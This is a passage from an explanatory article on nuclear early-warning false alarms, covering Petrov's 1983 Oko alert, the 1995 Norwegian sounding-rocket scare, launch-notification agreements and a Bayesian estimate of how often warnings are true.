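Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system." He recalled that a few weeks earlier another radar system, PARCS, had reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was falling out of orbit. "High confidence" evidently meant only that the radar was working and was tracking something, whether or not it was a missile.

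Two days later, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still undetermined. Investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. A decaying Soviet space object was possible but had come to look less probable, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles anyway. Odom thought officials might never learn the cause. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. They may have had results that Odom lacked, but his memo makes their explanation less certain.

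The officers at Mount Hebo could not explain what their old radar, nicknamed "Fuzzy-7", had detected, but the conference could still reject the warning. The other radars had reported nothing, which was evidence against a missile, provided they were working and covered the same stretch of sea. Odom added that he could have connected Brzezinski and Carter instantly, but they would have had only the same uncertain data.

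### Why the Oko satellites looked at the edge of the earth

The Soviet satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye." *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the fullest public explanation of its design, based on orbital mechanics, the physics of infrared light and published information. Nine Oko satellites followed long elliptical orbits that took 12 hours and ranged in altitude from about 1,200 to about 32,000 kilometers. Once a day, each satellite reached its highest point over northern Europe. From there it could see all the missile fields in the continental United States at a grazing angle, close to the visible edge of the earth.

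This angle was meant to guard against false alarms. A satellite looking straight down has to pick out a rocket's exhaust against sunlight, including infrared light, reflected by clouds and the ground. Seen from the side, a rising missile soon appears against black space, where only a few astronomical objects could confuse the detector.

A filter could remove more of the sunlight. Forden and his coauthors believe that the satellites observed at a wavelength of either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Burning rocket fuel produces mainly water vapor and carbon dioxide. When hot, both gases glow strongly at 2.7 micrometers, and carbon dioxide also does at 4.3, so the exhaust is bright at either wavelength. In the cold atmosphere, the same gases absorb sunlight on its way to the satellite. The grazing angle lengthens the light's path through the lower air, so the gases absorb even more of the reflected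 light.

The atmosphere hid the missile as well as the sunlight, so a satellite could not detect a missile below about 10 to 15 kilometers using the shorter wavelength, or below 30 to 40 kilometers using the longer one. The designers gave up detecting missiles during roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

American satellites looked down at the earth and used computers to remove the background. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, judged that Russia seemed to lack the technology for such detectors. Forden and colleagues doubted this. They thought the Soviet satellites' sideways view was more likely a clever way to use satellites that could each see only a small part of the earth at a time, although they did not know whether Soviet detectors were sensitive enough to work any other way.

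### The sunlight explanation

On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was on watch and just reaching the top of its orbit. Northern Europe below it was dark, while the sun was shining on Montana. In a sidebar on the incident, Forden and colleagues calculate that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base, the main American missile field, would have continued on to the sun when the alarm sounded.

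They suggest that scattered high clouds lay over Malmstrom. Such clouds are above much of the air that normally absorbs reflected sunlight, so more sunlight than usual would have reached the satellite. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent many times more light toward the detector. The computer would have misidentified the glare as rocket exhaust and reported one launch after another as different clouds began to reflect the sun.

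Later accounts often give sunlight reflected off clouds as the established cause. Chatham House, a London research institute, writes in a case study that later assessments traced the alarm to reflected sunlight. Forden and his coauthors were more careful, calling the clouds a "guess" and their account speculation based on their analysis. The alignment with the sun can be checked from the satellite's orbit and the date, so it is fairly certain, but the article cites no weather observation from Montana that day, which leaves the clouds much less so. Clouds are still a plausible cause, as CBO also lists bright sunlight reflected by high clouds among the things warning satellites have to distinguish from missiles. Such a reflection would also explain why all the launches seemed to come from one base and why the alarm happened within days of the equinox.

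Chatham House reports that Petrov, the officer on duty, checked readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the first warning. This does not fit the sunlight explanation, because a mirror-like reflection goes mainly in one direction and should not have reached a satellite elsewhere in its orbit. Perhaps the matching readings came from the same satellite, or the detail is a mistake in the retelling. If other satellites did report the launches independently, the sunlight explanation is incomplete, and a fault in the ground computers becomes more plausible.

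### Five launches at Serpukhov-15

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control center south of Moscow, shortly after midnight. He knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs and also worked regular 12-hour shifts at the center. According to Chatham House, he was covering for a sick colleague that night.

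Petrov described the alarm in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch." The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest." He sat still for a few seconds. A minute later the siren went off again for a second missile, and the system then reported three more. The message changed from "launch" to "missile strike."

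According to an account in the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers were in the room below Petrov's command post. They jumped up and looked toward him, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. He recalled that his legs felt like cotton.

Petrov had no rule for how long he could think before reporting, but he knew that every second he took left his leaders less time. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. A note added to Peace Magazine's reprint of the sidebar *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) draws on Petrov's interview with the journalist David Hoffman. According to the note, he reached his judgment less than five minutes after the alert began. He then had to wait, and he told the BBC that it was 23 minutes before he realized nothing had happened.

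### How good were Petrov's reasons?

Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the computer's warning. A reason counts as evidence of a false alarm only if it rests on something he was more likely to observe in a false alarm than in a real attack. Some of his reasons meet that standard much better than others.

Petrov understood that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, so he decided that five missiles were too few for a real one. Chatham House adds that he did not expect an attack to come from a single base. The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm, because an all-out strike would very probably have produced far more than five detections, while a few stray reflections could easily produce five. When only one missile was on the screen, he could not yet know whether others would follow. After the fifth, the evidence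 became stronger with each minute that passed without another launch.

But this was an argument about American intentions, and he used it to decide whether the missiles existed. It gave him reason to doubt a planned first strike, but little reason to rule out an accidental launch, an unauthorized one or a small strike on the leadership in Moscow, which the Soviets feared at the time. If five real missiles had been fired by mistake, he would have had the same grounds for dismissing them.

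Russia Matters reports that the Soviet military put its Oko satellite system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. According to Chatham House, 12 of the satellites had already failed and Petrov had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. He therefore had good reason to give any Oko warning less weight, but this did not help him tell whether a particular warning was false, because he would have distrusted the system just as much during a real attack. The software faults he knew at first hand were a stronger reason for doubt than the failed satellites, which would cause missed launches rather than false alarms.

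A less discussed reason to doubt the alarm, though one more specific to that night, was that its reliability rating was too high. Petrov told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that one could pass them all under those circumstances. Chatham House reports that the console displayed "3," the highest reliability rating, which the system should not have been technically able to give in such conditions. If that is right, a real launch should have received a lower rating, and the highest rating pointed to a fault.

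Somebody who had not worked on the algorithms would probably have taken the top rating as confirmation. Even if the system could give that rating, it would have been poor confirmation, because all the checks examined the same signal. A reflection bright enough to resemble a rocket could pass one check after another. The agreement came from a single source, as it had in November 1979, when every American command post displayed the same simulated attack.

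Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the empty radar screens as another reason Petrov judged the alarm false, since radar was supposed to provide independent confirmation in the Soviet system. But the same account notes that the radars would have detected incoming missiles later than the satellites. Satellites gave about 30 minutes of warning and radars at most 15, so missiles from Montana would have flown for around 15 minutes before radar could detect them. Petrov decided in less than five, when the radar screens would have been empty even if the missiles were real.

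Ten minutes later, he could have learned a great deal from the radars. The 23 minutes he remembered waiting fit this timetable, because the radars should by then have been tracking any real missiles for about eight minutes.

Soviet over-the-horizon radars were meant to detect missiles soon after launch by bouncing signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, as Podvig explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. They worked on a different principle from the satellites and could have confirmed or contradicted a satellite alarm in the first few minutes. But the radars disappointed their builders and never played a significant part, so the satellites were effectively the only source of warning during the first half of an ICBM's flight.

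Petrov told the BBC that another group of operators had registered no missiles, but that they were only a support service and the rules based the decision on the computer. Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check. The published accounts don't establish whether these operators could have seen a launch. If they could, their report was valuable evidence because they were looking by another method, but if the weather had blocked their view, it was no better evidence than the empty radar screens.

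Petrov also spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut," and he later put the odds at 50-50. The small number of missiles and the suspicious rating justified more confidence that the alarm was false, but he may have been remembering how he felt rather than how strong the evidence was. His message to headquarters was much firmer than his belief, since "malfunction" left out the chance that the attack was real.

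Petrov was only partly right when he told the BBC that nobody would have been able to correct a mistake of his. If he had dismissed a real attack, the radars would still have detected it about halfway through the flight, but Soviet leaders would have lost the extra warning from the satellites. If he had confirmed a false one, the radars would have shown no missiles at that point, but this would have corrected the mistake only if his superiors had waited.

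### What he reported, and who already knew

Almost all public information about that night comes from Petrov. The Soviet leadership kept the incident secret, and it became known only in the 1990s, through the memoirs of Colonel General Yuri Votintsev. Chatham House says its reconstruction rests mainly on Petrov's published interviews. Agreement between later articles is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and they disagree on some important points.

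| | BBC | Forden and colleagues | Chatham House |
|---|---|---|---|
| **His duty** | Register launches and report them to the leadership | Validate satellite warnings before they went to the main warning center | Verify warnings and give superiors his assessment |
| **What he did** | Decided not to report the missiles, but telephoned headquarters about a malfunction | Took no action | Reported a false alarm |
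| **Whether superiors had the alert** | Not discussed | Possibly, by automatic transmission | Disputed |
| **What a report of attack would have caused** | Almost certain retaliation | Unclear, as the launch arrangements are unknown | Possibly a preliminary command |

Accounts of what Petrov did differ mostly in wording. He reported the alarm as a malfunction, not as an attack. Saying that he "took no action" is true only in the sense that he did not pass on a warning. The popular belief that he kept the alarm to himself is almost certainly wrong, because it contradicts his own account of the telephone call.

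Whether he broke the rules is harder to establish. The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions, since protocol required a judgment based on the computer's readings. But according to the same article, that judgment was the duty officer's to make, and in both other accounts his job was to check the warning. A center that had to validate warnings must have had some authority to reject one. He probably departed from the expected procedure by trusting his own reasoning over the computer's, but did not disobey an order.

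How much depended on Petrov depends on how the alert reached his superiors. If it went up the chain only through him, he could stop it. If it was sent automatically, they already had it and needed him to tell them whether to believe it. Forden and colleagues thought automatic transmission possible because Petrov's account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information. The note in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* is more definite, placing the alert at General Staff headquarters before he decided. The writer Eric Schlosser, whom Chatham House quotes, gives a similar version.

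Automatic transmission is more likely, since headquarters would have had little reason to call about an alarm it had not received. If so, Petrov's decision served as advice. It was probably the most expert advice available in those minutes, but others could have questioned it.

### Would a report of attack have led to a launch?

The claims that Petrov saved the world and that a machine in his place would have started a war both depend on the assumption that Soviet leaders would have fired missiles on his word.

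Several steps lay between an alarm at Serpukhov-15 and a launch. According to a passage by Hoffman that Chatham House quotes, Petrov's report had to pass through the warning system's headquarters and the General Staff before it reached the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. At each step, someone could have asked why there were only five missiles and whether any radar had detected them.

Soviet policy also made an immediate launch less likely. According to Chatham House, the policy is believed to have been launch under attack instead of launch on warning. Unlike the American term, launch under attack here means firing after the first warheads have exploded but before the rest arrive. A warning alone could lead to a preliminary command, which would have unlocked the command system so it could carry a launch order. That step would have been dangerous in a tense month, but leaders could have taken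 it without firing anything.

The size of the reported attack also mattered, because five missiles from one base were far fewer than the planners had in mind. Russian experts said that the doctrine required detection of a massive American attack, although some Western analysts believed that a smaller one would be enough. Podvig's history of the warning system supports the Russian account. He found that the military gave the system a rather limited role in nuclear operations and never required it to detect isolated launches.

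However, Blair believed that launch on warning had become central to Soviet planning, and US-Soviet relations were very bad in September 1983. In 1981, Andropov, then head of the KGB, had thought an American first strike likely enough to start Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs of one. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. On September 1, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 269 people on board. The fighter pilot had reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but nobody on the ground called off the attack because of them. The shootdown showed that a Soviet chain of command could act on a mistaken identification, and leaders who expect an attack are quicker to believe a report of one.

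Shooting down one aircraft over Soviet territory is still very different from starting a nuclear war. To launch on Petrov's report, Soviet leaders would have had to accept five missiles as an attack, depart from what most evidence suggests was their policy, and act before radars could confirm the report. The BBC states that retaliation was almost certain but cites only protocol and the political climate as evidence. A confirmed warning would probably have led to an alert and a frightening fifteen minutes, and a launch seems much less likely. No public record shows how Andropov or the General Staff would have behaved, so nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a launch.

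### The reprimand and the second viewing angle

Petrov received no decoration. The BBC reports that a few days later he got an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. Forden and colleagues write that he was investigated and believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. It was easier to blame a person than to admit that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. In a 2004 interview that Chatham House quotes, Petrov said that if the army had decorated him, it would have had to hold someone responsible for the false alarm, starting with the eminent scientists who had received billions to develop the system.

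Petrov's account of the investigators' motives is hard to check, and he had a personal interest in it. Still, his treatment could reasonably have taught other duty officers the wrong lesson, that it was safer to pass the computer's warning on, since, as he said, nobody would have objected if he had done so. He kept silent for ten years because he thought the failure shameful for the Soviet army. He later received international awards but never considered himself a hero. He told the BBC that it had been his job, "but they were lucky it was me on shift that night."

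In response to the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began in 1984 to dedicate one geostationary warning satellite to backing up the others, according to Forden and colleagues. A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, in this case over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the American missile fields from a very different direction than the satellites in elliptical orbits did. Since a mirror-like reflection depends on the exact angle between the sun, the cloud and the observer, at least one of the two views would be free of it at any moment. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

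The timing fits the sunlight explanation but doesn't prove it. The main article by the same authors reports that satellites had occupied the Atlantic position almost continuously since 1983, so the deployment may have begun before the alarm, or soon after it but for other reasons. They also think a later generation of geostationary satellites had a separate and perhaps more important purpose, which was to watch the oceans for missiles from American submarines.

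The second viewing angle gave a duty officer a check he could use in the first minutes, long before the radars could help. But it still compared two infrared satellites, so it was not independent confirmation. Soviet satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground for processing. If the same programs handled both feeds, an error in them could have produced matching reports of a launch that neither satellite had detected.

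## Is a real launch an attack? The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar in the far northwest detected a large rocket climbing from northern Norway. Unlike the missiles reported in the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, this rocket was real, so more sensors would only have confirmed it. The officers had to work out its purpose. The radar worked as it should have, but its operators lacked information that Norway had sent out a month earlier. *Strategic Command and Control*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, nevertheless calls the event a "major malfunction" of Russian early warning.

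### A science rocket on a missile's path

The Black Brant XII was a four-stage sounding rocket, a type that carries instruments above the atmosphere and falls back without entering orbit. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from the Andøya range, on an island off northwestern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was 21 meters long, weighed about six tons and flew for 23 minutes, according to *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995), a newspaper report published nine days after the launch. It climbed to about 1,450 kilometers. The Norwegians had launched some 600 research rockets before it, but by most accounts none was as large.

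The Norwegian rocket was smaller than a Trident II, the missile on American submarines, which weighs nearly 60 tons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) nevertheless describes the two as roughly the same size. A radar operator has to go by a rocket's speed, its direction and how it drops its stages, and the two were similar in those respects. According to Chatham House, the Norwegian rocket's first stage came from a retired American tactical missile.

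The location was also alarming. Bruce Blair told PBS Frontline's *russian roulette* that the Russian military takes any unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously, because Trident submarines sometimes patrol there. A missile from that direction could reach the Russian submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes, according to a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998).

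General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said soon afterward that on the best trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometers, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. A simple rule roughly supports that range. If an object thrown straight up reaches a height *h*, the same throw at 45 degrees carries it about 2*h*. A rocket that climbs 1,450 kilometers could fly about 2,900, and the Black Brant's northward speed would have added somewhat to that. Moscow is actually about 1,850 kilometers from Andøya, well within that range.

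But the rocket went nearly straight up, which makes little sense for a missile aimed at a city. Western officials later suggested to Hoffman that the Russians may have feared a single missile that would explode high above the earth to open a larger attack. Gamma rays from such an explosion knock electrons loose in the air below, and the electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics over a huge area. The explosion can also temporarily blind radars.

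In 1983, Petrov's best argument for a false alarm was the small number of missiles. That argument is weaker in this scenario, because an attack that opens with a blinding explosion would begin with just one. *This Week in History* (Russia Matters, 2020) quotes two Russian military publications that described the scenario in 2014. The statements it quotes from the week of the launch don't mention such an attack, so later writers may have added this fear to the story.

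### The notice and where it stopped

The Norwegian foreign ministry notified foreign embassies in Oslo of the planned launches on December 21, 1994, in a note that Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project published in 2005. The note announced one four-stage Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets, which could be launched on any day from January 15 to February 10, between 5 a.m. and noon local time. The ministry gave coordinates for where each stage would fall, asked the embassies to inform their governments and said no reply was necessary. Higgins reports that Norway also issued a notice to airmen and, on the day of the launch, told ships and regional air traffic controllers the exact time and place. A Russian scientist was visiting the range that day.

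Accounts differ on where the note was lost. Senator Pat Roberts told the US Senate in 1998 that it had been "lost in the mail," Hoffman wrote that it disappeared in the Russian bureaucracy, and some later accounts blame the Russian foreign ministry. But on the Monday after the launch, Yury Fokin, a department head at the foreign ministry, said that his ministry had forwarded the announcement to the defense ministry twice, on December 28 and December 30. The defense ministry would not comment, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. Fokin had an interest in clearing his own ministry, but he gave specific dates that the military could have denied and didn't. The note probably reached the defense ministry but didn't get from there to the radar crews.

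It is also possible that someone in the military read the note but missed how much bigger this rocket would be, as Podvig suggested in 2005. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he now considers it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps their command center, never received the note.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the note got lost, Russia needed a better way of getting such notices to its duty officers. If an official took it for notice of another routine launch from Andøya, Norway needed to explain clearly how this launch differed. The note gave neither the rocket's size nor its altitude. A careful reader could have inferred them only from the fourth stage's planned impact coordinates, about 1,800 kilometers north of the range and less than 500 kilometers from the pole.

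Even if the note had reached the right officer, it would have left some doubt, because it gave a launch window of seven hours a day for 27 days. But the officer could have compared the radar track with the launch site, direction and landing area in the note. An attacker could announce a fake experiment as cover, but a missile headed for Russia could not stay on course for an announced landing area near the pole.

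### From Olenegorsk to Yeltsin

The rocket took off at 6:24 GMT, 9:24 a.m. in Moscow. The radar that detected it stands near Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula, more than 700 kilometers to the east, so the curve of the earth hid the rocket until it was roughly 40 kilometers up. According to Hoffman, the fourth stage burned out 93 seconds after launch. The operators probably first detected the rocket shortly before that.

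Hoffman's account of what happened next relies largely on Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the president's nuclear briefcase. The operators knew they could be reprimanded for a panicky false warning. They also remembered Mathias Rust, the young German who flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses in 1987 and landed in Red Square, and they did not want to be blamed for the next intruder. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. This was a better report than Petrov's 1983 report of a malfunction, because it included only what the radar could establish.

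The report went to a general on duty, who also thought it safer to pass the alert on than to be blamed for a disaster. He sent it into the command network, which set off alarms on the three briefcases held by President Boris Yeltsin, Defense Minister Pavel Grachev and General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff. By this account, Yeltsin was on the telephone with the other two within minutes, and all three followed the rocket on their terminals. If Devyanin is right about people's motives, the alert could reach the president without anyone along the way concluding that Russia was under attack.

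In 1997, Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, described a more automatic process. He wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and activated the system all the way up to the briefcase, and that the alert level returned to normal within minutes.

No public account gives reliable times for these steps. Hoffman estimated that a Russian president who wanted to retaliate before the missiles arrived would have about eight minutes to decide. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* puts the whole process at ten minutes and says tracking had already taken most of that time, but cites no source for this.

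The public heard about the launch that afternoon. The Russian news agency Interfax, relying on a senior military source, reported that Russian air defenses had shot down an intruding rocket. Russia had no missile defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. By then currency traders had begun buying dollars, and a Norwegian bank had telephoned the rocket range to ask whether it was responsible.

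### How the track answered the question

While a rocket's engines are burning, nobody can predict exactly where it will land, because every second of thrust moves the landing point. According to the Norwegian note, the second stage was to fall about 14 kilometers from the range, the third about 460 kilometers away and the fourth about 1,800. A computer that predicted the landing point after each stage burned out would have had to revise the prediction when the next stage fired.

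After the last stage burned out, gravity alone determined the path, and the radar's computer could calculate the landing point from the rocket's position and velocity. The measurements didn't need to be very precise. An error of 100 meters per second in the sideways speed would shift the landing point by about 120 kilometers over 20 minutes, far too little to make a rocket headed for the polar ice appear to be headed for Moscow. An officer told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that the path had pointed toward Spitsbergen, the main island of the Svalbard archipelago, so the situation had required "no extraordinary actions."

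The discarded stages may have caused some confusion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says that one of Yeltsin's commanders reportedly took them for additional warheads. But the stages were falling into the sea to the north, so tracking them would also have shown that they didn't threaten Russia.

The track was weaker evidence against a blinding explosion. Even as the rocket moved away, it was high enough above the Norwegian Sea to stay in view of the Olenegorsk radar, so a warhead on board could still have exploded within the radar's sight. This became less likely as the rocket passed its highest point, about 12 minutes after launch, and nothing followed it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that Russia's satellites still watched for American ICBMs around the clock, so a large launch from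 the United States would have shown up. But the satellites that watched the missile fields could not detect launches from the ocean, and Russia's other satellites had gaps in their coverage.

### The Kuril launches of March 1980

American officers had faced the same question on the evening of March 14, 1980, during the Soviet missile exercise in the Kuril Islands. Launches there were not unusual, but one missile's possible landing area, called its "fan," reached as far as Oregon.

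According to Odom's memo of the following day, SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. At 9:32 NORAD and the NMCC convened a Threat Assessment Conference, and the NEACP, the president's airborne command post, began to roll. Odom was on the line within a minute. The conference ended after five minutes, once the officers had determined that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

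The fan of possible impact points narrows as the engines finish burning, and when it no longer included North America, the officers knew the launch did not threaten the continent. Odom thought they might have avoided the conference, since they had quickly sorted out the "anomalies" on their displays, but he judged that calling it had been prudent.

The Americans knew the launch area and had seen missiles rise from it before, so their problem was easier than the one the Russians faced in 1995. The Russians knew Andøya just as well, but the rockets they were used to seeing from there were much smaller than this one.

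### Was it the closest call of the missile age?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official who wrote a book on Russian war scares, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age." He argued that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in earnest, facing a threat that seemed real and able to order an immediate launch. Podvig told Russia Matters in 2020 that he would give the incident a 3 out of 10. He doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase that day and does not believe the alarm could have led to a launch.

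Claims about the incident have grown more dramatic over time. R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, testified about it cautiously in 1996. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, made a far more alarming claim in 2013.

| | In the days after the launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Yeltsin's briefcase** | Yeltsin said he had used it during the flight; Higgins reported that some Western observers suspected he had made this up | Hoffman (1998): alarms on all three briefcases. Podvig (2025): probably not used that day |
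| **Readiness of nuclear forces** | No change mentioned in the remarks by Yeltsin and Kolesnikov that Higgins quotes | Woolsey (1996): "some sort of" alert, but not a full one. Sokov (1997): reportedly did not reach launch crews. Blair (1998): a signal went out to raise readiness. Smithsonian magazine: submarine commanders received orders to prepare |
| **Advice to launch** | None mentioned | Cirincione (2013): believed that senior officers told Yeltsin he had to launch |

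Yeltsin himself is the main source for the claim that he used the nuclear briefcase. The day after the launch, on a trip to Lipetsk, he told reporters that he had used it for the first time and had followed the rocket "from beginning to end." But he also boasted that "not a minute passed" before the military knew where the rocket had come from, how fast it was going and where it would land, and if that was true, he had no launch decision to make.

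He also had a motive to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya was going badly and had damaged the army's reputation. Two days after the launch, the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* wrote that the rocket had been useful for a propaganda counteroffensive. Kolesnikov said three separate tracking stations had followed the rocket, and he hoped foreign observers who spoke of Russia's military decline would take note. *Izvestia*'s sources said in 1997 that the warning forces were resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces and wanted to show the president how useful they were.

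A motive to exaggerate does not prove that Yeltsin made the story up. Podvig adds that no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed that the briefcases were active on January 25. He also says some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day, but he cites only a message that Blair sent him in 2014. On the other side, Devyanin knew the equipment well, and the MIT physicist Postol (2015) treats it as known that the military kept Yeltsin informed while the rocket was in flight. The warning probably reached a command center in Moscow, but it is uncertain whether it reached Yeltsin before the rocket came down.

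The claim that Russia came close to launching is much more doubtful. According to Podvig, even if the three men did confer, standard procedure would have let them issue only the preliminary command, which unlocks the command system without ordering a launch. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. No account says that the three men issued even the preliminary command. Podvig also writes that the warning system distinguishes "a single target" from "a massive launch," and a lone research rocket would have been a single target. Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a leading military research institute, told Hoffman that he saw no danger, "none at all." As a Russian official he could be expected to play the incident down, but Podvig's account of the procedure supports him.

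Russia's declared policy has since become less reassuring. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine explicitly allows the use of nuclear weapons once Russia has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep an attacker guessing and that actual procedures have changed little.

Cirincione's claim would be the most serious if true, but he introduced it with "We believe," and he names no witness in the passage that Russia Matters quotes. Other retellings contain clear errors. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, headlined its account "Russia almost launches a nuclear attack." *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil*, from NTI, a group that campaigns against nuclear dangers, wrongly dates the launch to June and describes Yeltsin as defying protocol. The Center for Arms Control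 and Non-Proliferation states that Russian news did not report the incident for a week, but Interfax reported it the same day.

Postol made a more convincing argument for concern, one that does not depend on the briefcase. He told Hoffman that the incident showed people on high alert when there was no crisis, and asked him to imagine the same thing at a time of high tension. The officers would have had the same radar track and the same missing letter, but they would have been expecting an attack.

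### Launch notices and the center that never opened

After two meetings in Moscow, a Russian deputy foreign minister and the Norwegian ambassador declared the matter closed and called it a misunderstanding. Norway then revised its notification procedures.

A 1988 agreement already required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any ICBM or SLBM launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. The notices go through dedicated offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments had agreed to set up in 1987. Had the agreement been in force in 1980, it would have covered that year's Kuril launches. It did not apply to the Black Brant, a scientific rocket launched by a third country. Chatham House points out that Russia and Norway had no comparable link in 1995 and still had none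 when it published its study.

A more ambitious plan would have helped officers while a rocket was in the air. Presidents Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share early-warning data, and in 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked there side by side with launch data from both countries' warning systems, so a Russian officer puzzled by a rocket over Norway could have asked an American colleague about it. The center would have been much less useful in a confrontation, when Russian officers would have had good reason to distrust data from the country they suspected of attacking.

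The two countries tried a temporary version in Colorado around New Year 2000, when governments worried that computer date errors might cause false warnings. The permanent center was due to open the following year, but negotiators could not agree on taxes and legal liability, and it never opened. The two sides also never carried out a companion agreement of December 2000 that would have extended advance notices to most space launches.

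Since 2002, the Hague Code of Conduct has committed its members, including Russia, the United States and Norway, to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. The code is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it does not clearly cover sounding rockets, which are not weapons and do not reach orbit. Notices like the one for the Black Brant therefore still depend largely on the launching country's practice.

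The 1988 agreement appears to still be in force in 2026. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Hague Code is also still in operation, though members have followed it unevenly. Russia and China have had a separate launch notification agreement since 2009. The joint center planned for Moscow has still not opened.

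## How likely is it that a warning is true?

An officer can complete all three checks and still not know whether an attack is under way. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the probability of an attack by combining the base rate, which is how often attacks happen, with the strength of the evidence in a particular warning. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can calculate the base rate from past attacks. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American warning system, treats probability as a degree of belief instead.

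### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The rule is simplest when written with odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or one chance for and four against. In this form:

> odds of attack after the warning = odds of attack before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving a given warning during an attack, divided by the chance of receiving it when there is no attack. If the ratio is 1, the warning does not change the odds of an attack. Every figure in the following example is an assumption.

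| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Serious false alarms | 2 a year |
| Time window | Half an hour (17,520 windows a year) |
| Chance that the system detects a real attack | 95% |
| Chance of attack in a calm year | 0.1% |
| Chance of attack on one day of a severe crisis | 1% |
| Chance that a second sensor stays silent in an attack | 5% |
| Chance that a second sensor stays silent in a false alarm | 99% |

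Only the first figure has much basis in the record. Hart and Goldwater counted four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980, or about two a year.

In a calm year, the odds of an attack in any given half hour are about 1 to 17.5 million. The system has a 95 percent chance of detecting an attack and a 1 in 8,760 chance of raising a false alarm in that half hour, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 × 8,760, or about 8,300. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of roughly 1 to 2,100, a probability of about 0.05 percent. An attack is thousands of times more likely than it was before the warning, but the warning is still almost certainly false, even though the system detects 95 percent of attacks.

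On the crisis day, the 1 percent risk is spread over 48 half hours, so the odds of an attack before the warning are about 1 to 4,800. The sensor is the same, so the likelihood ratio is too, and the odds after the warning are 1.7 to 1, or about a 63 percent chance that it is true. The length of the window hardly matters, because a longer one would raise the chances of an attack and of a false alarm in the same proportion. With these figures, an alarm is more likely true than false only if the chance of an attack that day is above about 0.6 percent.

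The right false-alarm rate to use is the rate of false alarms as convincing as the one on the screen. If an officer instead counted every detection that led to a conference about a possible threat, around a hundred a year in 1979 and 1980, the estimated probability that a warning is true in a calm year would drop to about 0.001 percent.

### What a second sensor adds

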